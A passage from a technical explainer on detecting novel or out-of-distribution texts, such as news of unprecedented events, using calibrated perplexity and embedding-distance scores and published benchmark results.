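The remedy is to compare each text only with calibration texts from its own group. The p-value formula stays the same, but *n* becomes the number of calibration texts in the group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. It keeps the false alarm rate within the limit in every group if the designer fixes the groups without looking at the calibration scores and if calibration and new texts are exchangeable within each group. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a physics paper, uses this method to set separate thresholds for particle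 showers in five energy ranges.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of inputs often corrects for a difference unrelated to novelty. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitored another signal and found that its normal value differed among news summaries, mathematics problems, code and chat. The signal still detected unusual inputs in all four, so only the threshold needed to change.

More groups mean fewer calibration texts in each. Four ranges of length, three languages and five genres make 60 groups. Even if a year's 110,000 reports were spread evenly, each group would have about 1,800 texts, so its p-values could not fall below about 0.0005. Most offices would do better with a few groups chosen by the differences they find in their alarms.

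If a publisher's feed already contains garbled text when the office collects the calibration set, a separate threshold for that publisher will let garbled text pass as normal. For a publisher with no past reports, the office has to use the general threshold until it has enough reports to set a separate one.

### Alarms for scores that are too low

A two-sided threshold also flags texts with unusually low scores, such as the garbled line that repeats fifty times. The office computes one p-value from the calibration texts that score at least as high as the new text, computes another from those that score at least as low, and doubles the smaller one. With 999 calibration texts and a limit of 5%, the new text raises an alarm if its score is among the 25 highest or 25 lowest of all 1,000 texts.

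The drawback is that a high-scoring report must now be in the top 2.5% to be flagged, instead of the top 5%. If the office cares more about surprising reports than repetitive ones, it can split the 5% unevenly, for example by flagging the 40 highest scores and the 10 lowest.

A missing lower threshold is hard to notice because the inputs it would have flagged raise no alarm. The office can check for this by running a few repeated lines and empty templates through the detector.

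### Combining perplexity with distance

Perplexity and embedding distance respond to different features of a text, so the office may want to use both. With embeddings of 2,560 numbers, the squared distance varies by about 70 between ordinary reports, while average surprisal varies by perhaps half a bit. Adding the two scores would therefore give almost the same result as using the distance alone. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to convert each score to a p-value before combining them.

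The table compares four standard ways to combine two p-values. Report A has p-values of 0.004 and 0.60, so it is very unusual by one score and ordinary by the other. Report B has a p-value of 0.06 on both scores.

| Method | How it combines them | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Doubles the smaller p-value | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Simes | Takes the lower of the doubled smaller p-value and the larger p-value | 0.008 | 0.06 |
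| Fisher | Adds their logarithms | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Stouffer | Converts both to a normal scale and adds them | 0.045 | 0.014 |

With a limit of 2%, Bonferroni, Simes and Fisher flag only Report A, and Stouffer flags only Report B. Bonferroni suits an office that expects novelty to show up in one score at a time, and Stouffer suits one that expects weak signs of it in both. Reehorst and Schniter propose a test that counts mainly unusual scores, so an ordinary result on one score can barely cancel a strange result on the other. Their test beat all four methods in their experiments on images.

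Fisher's and Stouffer's methods assume that the scores are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same model and the same text. In the worst case, the two scores always agree, so Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice and a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces about 9%. The office would see too many alarms from the first night, even though each score alone has the right rate.

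The office can avoid the problem by treating the combined value as a new score and calibrating it on a further set of familiar texts. This calibration accounts for any agreement between the two scores, so the false alarm rate comes out right. The physics paper on particle showers similarly computes one p-value from the highest score over many regions of a shower. Combining the scores cannot help, though, if neither responds to what is new in the bank report.

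### When the calibration set ages

The guarantee fails when new texts of the familiar kind no longer resemble the calibration texts. If scores follow a normal distribution and new names and topics raise the scores of ordinary reports by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces about 13%, and the office would get 38 false alarms a night instead of 15, spread over every subject. A gradual rise over months suggests that the calibration texts are out of date, while a sudden jump suggests a change in the feed or the scoring model.

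If the calibration set doesn't match the real inputs, the false-alarm rate will be wrong from the start. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set a perplexity threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of prompts and measured 12% to 17% on prompts from real users. Adding more texts from the wrong source doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

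One correction is to give more weight to calibration texts that resemble current ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only if the old set contains some examples of everything that is now common. Reweighting also makes it harder to flag the texts with the largest weights, a problem that *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) analyses. Suppose a report's subject is 50 times as common now as when the office collected its 999 calibration texts, so the report has a weight of 50 and the calibration texts average 1. Its p-value cannot fall below 50 / (999 + 50), or about 0.048, so it could not raise an alarm at a 1% limit, however strange its score.

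Regularly replacing the calibration set with recent reports is simpler, but coverage of a crisis can then raise the threshold. If 60 of the 300 nightly reports concern the banking collapse and score higher than all the others, a threshold based on those 300 flags only 15 of the 60 and misses the other 45. The office should wait some weeks before using new reports for calibration, and check what happened during that time.

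An update to the set of reports used to compute the threshold should remove only those that an editor has judged to be novel. Most of the reports that raised an alarm were ordinary, and removing them lowers the next threshold. If each update removed every flagged report, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary reports would flag 9.75% after the first update and about 14% after the second.

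## How the scores do on texts close to the reference

Once the office has chosen a reference set, a score and a threshold, it needs to know how many novel texts its alarm would catch. Researchers usually measure this on collections they can label in bulk, such as articles from another publisher or requests for a service that an assistant doesn't offer. Results range from almost perfect detection to no better than chance. Most of this variation comes from how the novel texts differ from the familiar ones, and some comes from whether the detector had category labels or other texts to learn from.

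### News from another publisher

Ren and colleagues used their BBC-trained summariser to measure how well several scores separated new BBC articles from texts in other collections. The table gives the AUROC for the perplexity of the summary and for three scores computed from the article: the plain Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the output of a classifier trained to tell BBC articles from web pages.

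| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Every score that used the embedding easily detected the Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and even perplexity caught most of them. The CNN and Daily Mail articles were much harder to detect. They had a greater plain distance than a BBC article in only 65% of pairs, and perplexity did worse than chance. Ren and colleagues also scored whether each article supported its summary. This score reached only 0.440 on the same articles, so a check for unfaithful summaries would not have revealed the change of publisher either.

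The two distances and the classifier all used the same averaged embedding of the article, so that embedding contained the information that separates CNN from the BBC. A simple model shows how the plain distance could fail to separate them. Suppose CNN articles differ from BBC articles by five standard deviations in one of the embedding's 1,024 directions and not at all in the others. The squared distance of a BBC article averages about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, because every direction adds random variation. The squared distance of a CNN article averages only 25 more, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65. A classifier that used only the direction in which they differ would reach more than 0.999.

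The classifier learned which directions mattered by comparing BBC articles with web pages, and CNN articles evidently differ from the BBC's in a similar way. The relative distance uses the same web pages and recovers part of the gain. The bank report may also be unusual in only a few directions, but comparing wire reports with web pages would not necessarily show which ones.

How hard a collection is to detect also depends on the detector. With both distances, the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were harder to detect than those from the 38 publications, but with the classifier they were easier.

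The classifier has a drawback that AUROC doesn't capture. It gave articles from other publishers much the same scores as the Reddit stories and chat dialogues, whereas the relative distance scored them between those texts and the BBC articles. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest that the relative distance may be the better guide to when a summariser should decline a text, since a summariser can often handle articles from another newspaper well enough.

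Hofmann and colleagues repeated the news tests with the same kind of summariser and compared methods that train only on familiar texts. One of these, Deep SVDD, trains a small network to map familiar texts close to a single point and flags texts that land far from it. The figures are averages over five runs, each with a different split of the data.

| Method | CNN and Daily Mail: AUROC | FPR95 | 38 publications: AUROC | FPR95 |
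|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 99.39% | 0.738 | 88.49% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 92.16% | 0.864 | 64.02% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 74.20% | 0.914 | 36.05% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 12.88% | 0.985 | 5.78% |

AP-OOD did far better than the Mahalanobis distance on both collections. Its FPR95 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across the runs, so a lucky split can't explain the gap. The detector's size can't explain it either, because Hofmann and colleagues gave AP-OOD the same number of parameters as the covariance matrix. A version 16 times larger, trained on the whole BBC collection, raised the average AUROC on the summarisation task slightly, from 0.989 to 0.994.

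AP-OOD differs from the other three methods mainly in how it combines tokens, as the others start from a plain average. Its improvement therefore suggests that a few tokens account for much of what distinguishes a CNN article. These could be photo credits, datelines or other phrases that a publisher repeats, though Hofmann and colleagues' figures don't show which tokens matter. If so, AP-OOD partly recognises a publisher's layout, and removing such phrases before scoring would lower its AUROC.

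AP-OOD's advantage was smaller when Hofmann and colleagues scored the summary instead of the article. It then failed to flag about 30% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On the 38 publications, it missed 28%, while Deep SVDD missed 21%.

### Translating single sentences

The same two groups also tested translation from English to French, where the scores were computed from much less text. Ren and colleagues trained a model on sentence pairs from WMT15, the 2015 edition of an annual translation competition. Their novel inputs were three sets of news sentences and news discussions from the competition, five specialised collections, and informal Reddit comments.

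Computed from the source sentence, the relative distance reached an AUROC above 0.94 on passages from the Koran, computing texts, film subtitles and Reddit comments. On the three news sets it reached 0.80 to 0.87, while the plain distance reached only 0.53 to 0.67. Ren and colleagues note that because sentences are short, they vary less between collections than whole documents do. The first news of a crisis often arrives as a one-sentence flash, so these figures may be a better guide than those for full articles to what the office would see at such times.

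Ren and colleagues tried nine scores, including two tools that estimate translation quality, and none flagged the law texts. All nine had an AUROC between 0.355 and 0.511. With the relative distance, a law sentence usually looked more familiar than a sentence from the familiar test set. To find out why, they counted the words and short word sequences that each collection shared with the training data. The law texts had the highest overlap in single words, at 48.8%, and the second-highest overlap overall.

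The training data may therefore have contained a lot of similar material. If so, the scores were right and the label "novel" was wrong, since a benchmark label records only which collection a text came from. The office could make the same mistake by labelling every report from a new feed as novel when the feed mostly carried stories that the old ones had covered for years.

Without a background set, Hofmann and colleagues got weaker results on the same kind of test. They trained their own translation model, and the best method, AP-OOD applied to the translations, accepted 70% of the novel sentences on average at the usual threshold. It accepted 80% to 94% of the sentences in the three news sets and 88% of those in the law texts. It rejected more than half only in the computing texts and subtitles.

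Perplexity accepted 77% of the novel sentences on average, fewer than the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or Deep SVDD accepted on the translations. Nearest neighbours had a slightly higher AUROC than perplexity, however (0.744 against 0.723), so the ranking depends on the measure. On the 2014 news set, the average entropy of the model's predictions had the highest AUROC, 0.710, while AP-OOD reached at most 0.646. Average entropy is as simple to compute as perplexity and needs no reference embeddings.

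The two groups' perplexity results for translation are hard to reconcile. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.343 on computing texts and 0.359 on subtitles, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.913 on both. Reversing the direction of the score would only raise 0.343 to 0.657, so a swapped sign cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is training length, since Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Two teams can train nominally similar models on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about perplexity, so the office would have to test perplexity on its own scoring model.

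### When pretrained models are near perfect

These modest results seem to contradict Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), whose *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* concludes that pretrained language models are near perfect at detecting texts from another domain. They used RoBERTa, an older and fairly small model, without fine-tuning it. They scored each text by the Mahalanobis distance from the embedding of its opening marker to the nearest category mean. With posts from online discussion groups as the familiar texts, the AUROC was 1.000 on six of the seven other collections they tested and 0.990 on the seventh, a set of long film reviews.

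One of the six collections consisted of HuffPost news items, which Arora, Huang and He also used to test perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues ran a second test within that collection, with some of its categories as familiar texts and the others as novel. The same method had separated HuffPost items from discussion posts with an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0%. Between HuffPost categories, its AUROC fell to 0.550, barely better than chance, and its FPR95 rose to 93.9%. Nearest neighbours, which doesn't use the category labels, did better, with an AUROC of 0.816, but still accepted 84.5% of the novel items.

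The geometry of the embeddings explains much of this. Before fine-tuning, the averages of different HuffPost categories were only about 3 degrees apart, while a typical item was about 9 degrees from the average of its own category. The categories overlapped almost completely, so items from an unseen category fell among them. When Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the familiar items, the averages moved to about 89 degrees apart, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.550 to 0.877. The published figures for two of their three fine-tuning methods are identical in every column of this test, probably because of a copying mistake. However, the third method gave nearly the same AUROC, 0.876.

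Fine-tuning made detection worse when the novel texts came from an entirely different source. With discussion posts as the familiar texts and sentences from a reasoning benchmark as the novel ones, it lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to between 0.919 and 0.952, depending on the method. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned classifier pulls every input toward the categories it was trained on, so novel texts end up between them. Fine-tuning a scorer to sort wire reports by desk might therefore make it better at detecting an unfamiliar kind of report but worse at detecting a text that is not a wire report.

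Liu and colleagues found the same split between easy and hard tests in larger models, using Meta's LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion parameters, again without fine-tuning. When the novel texts came from other collections, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.991 for every model size. For the harder test, they took only the banking requests or only the travel requests from CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, and treated half of the request types as familiar and half as novel. On banking requests, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.896 and an FPR95 of 57%.

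Some of the remaining errors involve differences that a person might also overlook. If "what's my account balance" is a familiar request and a question about bills is novel, RoBERTa tends to accept "what are my bills this month" as familiar. LLaMA usually identifies that request as novel, but it accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to write out the name of the request type, instead of adding a classifier. This raised the AUROC on banking requests from 0.896 to 0.958 but made almost no difference when the novel texts came from a different source. Ten examples of each request type were enough to reach 0.937. An office with a few labelled reports for each desk could try this, although news desks overlap more than types of banking request do.

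Part of the apparent contradiction is a matter of definition. For Ren and colleagues, a near shift is a change of publisher within news. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the term for new categories within a single dataset. By their definition, CNN articles are not a near shift from BBC articles, because the style and layout change too. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for building text classifiers, use four grades instead of two:

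- close: unseen request types from a familiar scenario
- mid: requests from an unseen scenario in the same dataset
- far: texts from a different dataset
- very far: random gibberish

They used a fine-tuned BERT with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores category labels, and tested it on a mixture with equal numbers of texts from each grade. F1, which combines the share of novel texts that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.378 to 0.761 over four collections. These scores don't show which grades the detector misses. For example, a detector that caught all the texts from other datasets and all the gibberish, but nothing closer, would catch half of the novel texts. F1 is also lower when novel texts are rare, and here there were only about as many of them as texts in one large familiar category.

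The table groups the main tests by how the novel texts differ from the familiar ones. The fourth column lists what the detector had besides familiar texts.

| What changes | Texts | Detector | Extra information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source | Discussion posts, then HuffPost items | RoBERTa (Uppaal and colleagues) | Category labels | 1.000 |
| Whole source | Discussion posts, then other collections | LLaMA-7B (Liu and colleagues) | Category labels | 0.997 |
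| Whole source | BBC articles, then Reddit stories | Plain distance (Ren and colleagues) | None | 0.974 |
| Publisher | BBC, then CNN and Daily Mail | Plain distance (Ren and colleagues) | None | 0.651 |
| Publisher | BBC, then CNN and Daily Mail | Relative distance (Ren and colleagues) | Web pages | 0.828 |
| Publisher | BBC, then CNN and Daily Mail | AP-OOD (Hofmann and colleagues) | Web pages, only to choose settings | 0.975 |
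| Publisher | BBC, then CNN and Daily Mail | Classifier (Ren and colleagues) | Web pages | 0.997 |
| Subject | HuffPost, unseen categories | RoBERTa (Uppaal and colleagues) | Category labels | 0.550 |
| Subject | HuffPost, unseen categories | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (Uppaal and colleagues) | Category labels, also in training | 0.877 |
| Subject | Banking requests, unseen types | LLaMA-7B (Liu and colleagues) | Category labels | 0.896 |
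| Subject | Assistant requests, unsupported services | Qwen3-4B (Barkley and colleagues) | None | 0.903 |

Almost any method works when the whole source changes, with or without labels. When the publisher changes, the plain distance does poorly, and the best results come from comparing the texts with web pages or looking at tokens separately. Web pages are likely to help least with new subjects, because they cover the familiar subjects too. Category labels don't guarantee success, since RoBERTa had them and scored only 0.550. But the rows use different texts as well as different models, so we can't tell from the table how much better Qwen3-4B would do on HuffPost items.

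### Larger and newer models

Larger models detect new subjects better. On the CLINC150 requests for unsupported services, the label-free Mahalanobis distance of Barkley and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.903 with Qwen3-4B and 0.791 with BERT. The best older method in their comparison, which fine-tuned BERT on the familiar requests and on other text, reached 0.821.

AUROC understates the improvement. Barkley and colleagues also report the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the novel requests. This average rose from 0.447 with BERT to 0.683 with Qwen3-4B. Many alarms are still false, and a larger share would be false where novel texts are rarer than in this test.

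Larger models showed no such gain when the novel texts came from other collections, where BERT did slightly better than Qwen3. Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern with image models. On two collections of images chosen to be hard to tell from the familiar ones, the distance improved from about 0.71 to 0.865 and from about 0.70 to 0.908 between the smallest and largest models. On their six other image tests, it was close to perfect at every size on five and improved from 0.864 to 0.970 on the sixth.

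In Liu and colleagues' tests, the improvement with size was less steady. On banking requests, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.896, 0.905 and 0.895 for the three smallest sizes of LLaMA, and 0.951 for the 65-billion-parameter model. The FPR95 fell from 57% with the smallest model to 26% with the largest. On travel requests, cosine distance with the largest model had an AUROC of 0.976 and an FPR95 of 8%. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement at the largest size as a dramatic surge. With four sizes from one family, it is hard to tell a sudden jump from ordinary variation between models.

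The largest of these models dates from 2023, and the most recent, Qwen3-4B, is small. A current open model with hundreds of billions of parameters would probably separate unsupported requests better than either, because larger models did better in both families. These tests don't show how much better, or whether the same holds for news. Outsiders can't run the distance tests on closed flagship models because their hidden states aren't public.

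A larger scorer takes more resources to run, and the usual way to save memory can undo some of the gain. When Liu and colleagues stored the numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model with 8 bits each instead of 32, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.991 to 0.955 on a test where the source changed, which is normally the easy case. With 16 bits it was 0.990. The office should test the compressed version it plans to run rather than rely on figures for the full model.

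### New publishers and new events

The results above probably don't carry over to the bank report. The tests mostly changed the publisher, the type of text or the task, and kept the events ordinary. A bank report written during a crisis has the same publisher, format and task as before but describes unprecedented events. None of the studies measured whether the scores detect such events, so this is an inference from how the tests were built.

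In the news tests, articles from the BBC are labeled familiar and all others novel. A CNN article about a routine interest-rate decision therefore counts as novel, while a BBC article about an unprecedented event counts as familiar. The office wants a detector that flags the second article and accepts the first, but both of those answers would count as errors in these tests.

A high AUROC on such a test may even mean more false alarms. Suppose the wire service adds a regional agency that files 30 ordinary reports a night in its own house style. If AP-OOD flagged them as often as it flagged articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it would flag about 26 a night until the office added that agency's reports to the reference set. The bank report comes from the usual agency in the usual style, so it lacks the features that would make those 26 stand out.

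The tests that change the subject within one source are more like a crisis, and detection was weaker there. They still differ from a crisis, because their novel texts come from categories missing from the reference set, while the bank report would belong to the business category, which already has thousands of reports. The AUROC of 0.550 on unseen HuffPost categories is therefore a reason for caution about the plain distance, though it comes from an old model and Qwen3-4B might well do better.

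Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their work. It remains unclear how reliably performance on particular collections indicates a general ability to detect novel inputs, because most plausible inputs remain untested, including those that matter most to the office. A direct test would take all its texts from one agency and count as novel only the reports of events with no parallel in the reference set, so that recognising the publisher would not help a detector.

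## How the scores do on fluent news of unprecedented events

The nearest substitute for a test on unprecedented events is news written after a model's training cutoff. The outlets, format and language stay the same, but most of the events have many precedents, so these tests measure the effect of recency. The office has to know the size of that effect before it can look for an additional effect from events being unprecedented.

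### News from after the training data

In an early and detailed test, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (*Mind the Gap*, 2021) trained a language model with 287 million parameters on news published up to September 2017, and tested it on 24,000 articles from 2018 and 2019. They also trained a control model on the same amount of text, including other articles from those two years. Both models read the same test articles, so harder articles can't explain a difference between their scores. They needed the control because months with longer articles had higher perplexity regardless of the news they covered.

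On one collection of news, the older model's perplexity was 22.45 and the control's was 21.11. On a second, much larger collection, the older model's was 21.33 and the control's was 18.38, a gap of 16%. The second control had an easier task, since 35% of its training data came from the test years, compared with 6% for the first. The gap was wider for test articles published longer after the training data ended.

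These perplexities are per word, because Lazaridou and colleagues added up the surprisals of each word's pieces. They also looked at 287 newly common words, which appeared at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. Examples are "Ardern", after New Zealand's new prime minister, and "Novichok", the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England.

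| Words | Perplexity | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.45 | 4.5 |
| Newly common words, all mentions | 110 | 6.8 |
| First mention in an article | 695 | 9.4 |
| Second mention, first still in the context | 76 | 6.2 |
| Second mention, first no longer in the context | 2,719 | 11.4 |

After a word's first mention, the model can copy it from its context, so the second mention is much easier to predict. The last row covers articles too long for the model's context, but a wire report would fit. "Ardern" became common because of a change of government and "Novichok" because of a nerve-agent attack, so high surprisal is a weak indicator of an event's importance.

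Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, but common nouns accounted for most of the overall rise because they are far more frequent.

Later open models show the same decline. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured how well models compress text. This amounts to measuring perplexity, because the smallest size a model can compress a text to is the text's total surprisal in bits. They compared two generations of Meta's models on front-page BBC articles from every month from 2017 to 2023. LLaMA learned mostly from web pages collected up to 2020, and Llama 2 from data up to September 2022. Both compressed articles from before 2020 about equally well. LLaMA did much worse on later articles, while Llama 2's compression stayed level until its own cutoff and then declined sharply. *Dated Data*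 (2024) reports a similar rise in perplexity in early 2020 on New York Times articles, for models whose last web crawl dates from that time.

The rise in early 2020 coincided with the start of the Covid pandemic, but the comparison between Meta's two models suggests that an article's perplexity can rise just because it was published after the training data ends. Llama 2, which had training data from 2020 and 2021, compressed articles from those years as well as it compressed earlier ones. Its compression began to worsen in autumn 2022, when nothing on the scale of the pandemic was starting. These results don't show whether LLaMA's perplexity was higher on reports about the pandemic than on football reports from the same week.

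All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current one would probably predict both old and new articles better. It is less clear whether its performance would also decline more slowly over time. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a model 60% larger had 5.5% lower perplexity, but its performance declined at the same rate. They compared a small range of sizes, and current models are often more than a hundred times larger than the ones they tested.

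The cutoff is also blurred. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions about daily news and found that the accuracy of Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined gradually in the months before their stated cutoffs. It attributes this to how little recent news their training data contained. Articles from those months are therefore a poor sample of text the model knows well.

### How little a few new words add

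A report on an unprecedented event may contain several words that the model has hardly ever seen. Suppose that six words in a 500-word article are first mentions, with a perplexity of 695, and that the other 494 have the usual perplexity of 22. Each first mention then adds about 5 bits more than an average word. The six together add 30 bits, which is 0.06 bits a word over the whole article:

perplexity = 22 × 2^0.06 ≈ 22.9

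Six is a high estimate, because the 287 newly common words appeared 87,636 times in the test articles, an average of fewer than four times per article, counting repeats.

Whether a rise in perplexity from 22 to 22.9 is noticeable depends on how much ordinary articles differ from one another. This example assumes that their average surprisals have a standard deviation of half a bit per word. About two thirds of ordinary articles then have perplexities between 16 and 31, and the threshold for 5% false alarms is about 39. The six words raise the article's average surprisal by an eighth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.53. About 83 of the article's 500 words would have to be first mentions for it to reach the threshold.

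Lazaridou and colleagues also found direct evidence of this dilution when they kept training the model on new articles as it read them. The perplexity of newly common words fell by 40%, from 110 to 66, but overall perplexity fell by only about 1%, from 22.45 to 22.17. The overall figure therefore barely showed that the model had learned the new words.

First mentions raise perplexity more in a shorter text. In a 60-word news flash, the same six would raise it from 22 to about 31. Perplexity also varies more among flashes than among full reports. If single words have a standard deviation of 3 bits, the AUROC for such a flash is about 0.71. The first few lines of a breaking story may therefore be easier to detect than the full report that follows, if the office compares them with other flashes.

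Under the same assumption, the passage of time shifts the score more than the event does. The two gaps between the older model and its control correspond to 0.09 and 0.21 bits a word, compared with 0.06 for the six new words. If the office set its threshold for 5% false alarms on articles from before the cutoff, shifts of that size would raise the rate to between 7% and 11% on ordinary new articles. Calibrating on later articles removes this error, but the event's small contribution remains just as hard to detect. Averaging over many articles would reduce the spread, but that isn't possible with a single report.

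### Old and new events on Wikipedia

Research on membership inference, the problem of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data, provides a natural experiment. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tested methods for this on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events. It contains 394 pages created after 1 January 2023, on events too recent for the models to have read about, and 394 pages from before 2017, which the models had probably read.

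Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.67, averaged over five open models and over both the original pages and ChatGPT paraphrases of them. Shi and colleagues' Min-K% Prob, which averages over only the least probable 20% of a text's tokens, reached 0.72. Both methods did better with larger models and longer texts. On the original pages, perplexity reached 0.61 with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.71 with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

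Paraphrasing the pages hardly changed the results for perplexity, so the effect didn't depend on the model having memorised exact wording. The two sets of pages also differ in ways other than the familiarity of their events, so the office might be wrong to conclude that perplexity detects unfamiliar events, even moderately well.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) separated the same pages without a language model. One of its methods finds the dates mentioned in a page and labels the page old if the latest is before 2023. This method identified 52.3% of the old pages while mislabelling 5% of the new ones. A classifier that looks only at which words a page contains identified 94.7% at the same error rate. The best published method that used a language model, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, identified 43.2%.

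The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the word classifier learned from labelled examples of old and new pages and perplexity used none. But the date rule used no labelled examples either, and it also beat the refined method. Two other papers support the criticism. *SoK* (2024) independently found that word classifiers beat these methods, and identified differences between the two groups of texts in six datasets. *Leak It* (2026) repeated the test on WikiMIA and measured an AUROC of 0.970 for a word classifier. On another dataset, where both groups came from the same period, the AUROC fell to 0.556 for the date rule and 0.646 for the word classifier.

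Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no information about which texts a model was trained on. The office, however, needs to know whether anything distinguishes the bank report from the others that night, not whether it was in the training data. Dates, new office-holders and current topics distinguish texts written in 2023 from those written in 2016, but they appear in every report on tonight's wire. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) raises the same doubt about Min-K% Prob, suggesting that unseen texts may contain a few very improbable tokens when they come from a later period than the training data, but perhaps not when both come from the same period.

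Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those posted in February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in mid-March, or a phrase linked to a conference deadline that month. But when they used single words to tell the two months apart, they identified only 2.7% of the February papers at an error rate of 1%. When texts are only a few weeks apart, as reports on the same news wire roughly are, a detector loses most of the advantage it has with old and new pages.

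Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, have also separated headlines from before and after the model's cutoff with about 90% accuracy. The hidden states therefore contain information about recency, but a probe can get it from the same names and topics.

### What the Covid texts show

One test appears directly relevant to unprecedented events. Hofmann and colleagues ran several detectors on Pythia-160M, a very small model trained on the Pile, and used the Pile as the familiar text. One of their five novel collections is about Covid, which barely appears in the Pile. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors.

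| Novel texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Covid articles | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |

Perplexity did well on the Covid articles, scoring 0.895, and even better on Twitter posts. Hofmann and colleagues describe the Covid texts as articles related to long Covid, the lasting illness that can follow an infection, and cite Langnickel, Darms and colleagues (2022), *Continuous development of the semantic search preVIEW*. That paper describes a search engine for Covid preprints, which are research papers that scientists post before peer review. The Covid texts are therefore very probably research articles or their abstracts, not the news that the news assistant handles.

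Research abstracts differ from the average text in the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and papers, in their technical vocabulary, density of figures and length. Perplexity separated clinical notes from the Pile with a score of 0.859, almost as well as it separated the Covid articles, although these hospital records need not describe anything unprecedented. The Mahalanobis distance gave 0.757 for the notes and 0.755 for the Covid articles. Medical language could thus explain most of the Covid result, although the comparison can't rule out a contribution from the new disease. Abstracts on diseases known for decades would be a better control, because they would have the same style without the new subject.

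The result is also weaker by FPR95 than by AUROC. On the Covid articles, the FPR95 was 69% for perplexity, 98% for the Mahalanobis distance and 40% for AP-OOD.

Of the texts in the table, the companies' annual reports are closest in style to the bank report. By perplexity, they looked slightly more familiar than the Pile itself, and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. Annual reports repeat the same legal and financial phrases every year, so they are easy to predict. They also date from 1993 to 2020, so most of the events they describe were not new to the model. The result shows that formulaic business prose like the bank report's can lower perplexity, but not that perplexity would miss a banking collapse.

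### Four invented reports

Unprecedented events can be new in several ways, and each should affect the scores differently. Four invented reports illustrate this, each 400 tokens long and written in ordinary wire style. The figures for single tokens are assumptions. Ordinary text averages 3 bits a token, and the averages of ordinary reports again have a standard deviation of half a bit, so a report needs about 330 extra bits in total to exceed a threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

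Suppose a news report says, "Forty people in Lyon have died of velarosis, a disease that doctors first described last week, the health ministry said on Tuesday." The model might split the invented name into three tokens and give them 30 bits in total, 21 more than three ordinary tokens. This raises the average per token by 0.05 bits. But if the report repeats the name eight times, the model can copy it at perhaps 2 bits each time, 7 fewer than ordinary text of the same length. The repeats save 56 bits, which brings the average slightly below normal. A score based on the most surprising tokens would rise, as it does for any new name. The averaged embedding would lie near those of past outbreak reports, so the distance should be ordinary.

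In the sentence "The defence ministry said on Tuesday that it had rented the entire navy to a cruise company for the summer", every word is common and only the combination is new. If "rented", "navy" and "cruise" each have 10 bits more surprisal than usual, the report's average rises by 0.075 bits, or 0.15 standard deviations. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data, so it may misjudge this kind of report too. The marked words would still help an editor, who could see from "rented the navy" what is unusual. The embedding distance from past reports may be lower than usual, because a text that mixes defence and tourism can fall between those two groups.

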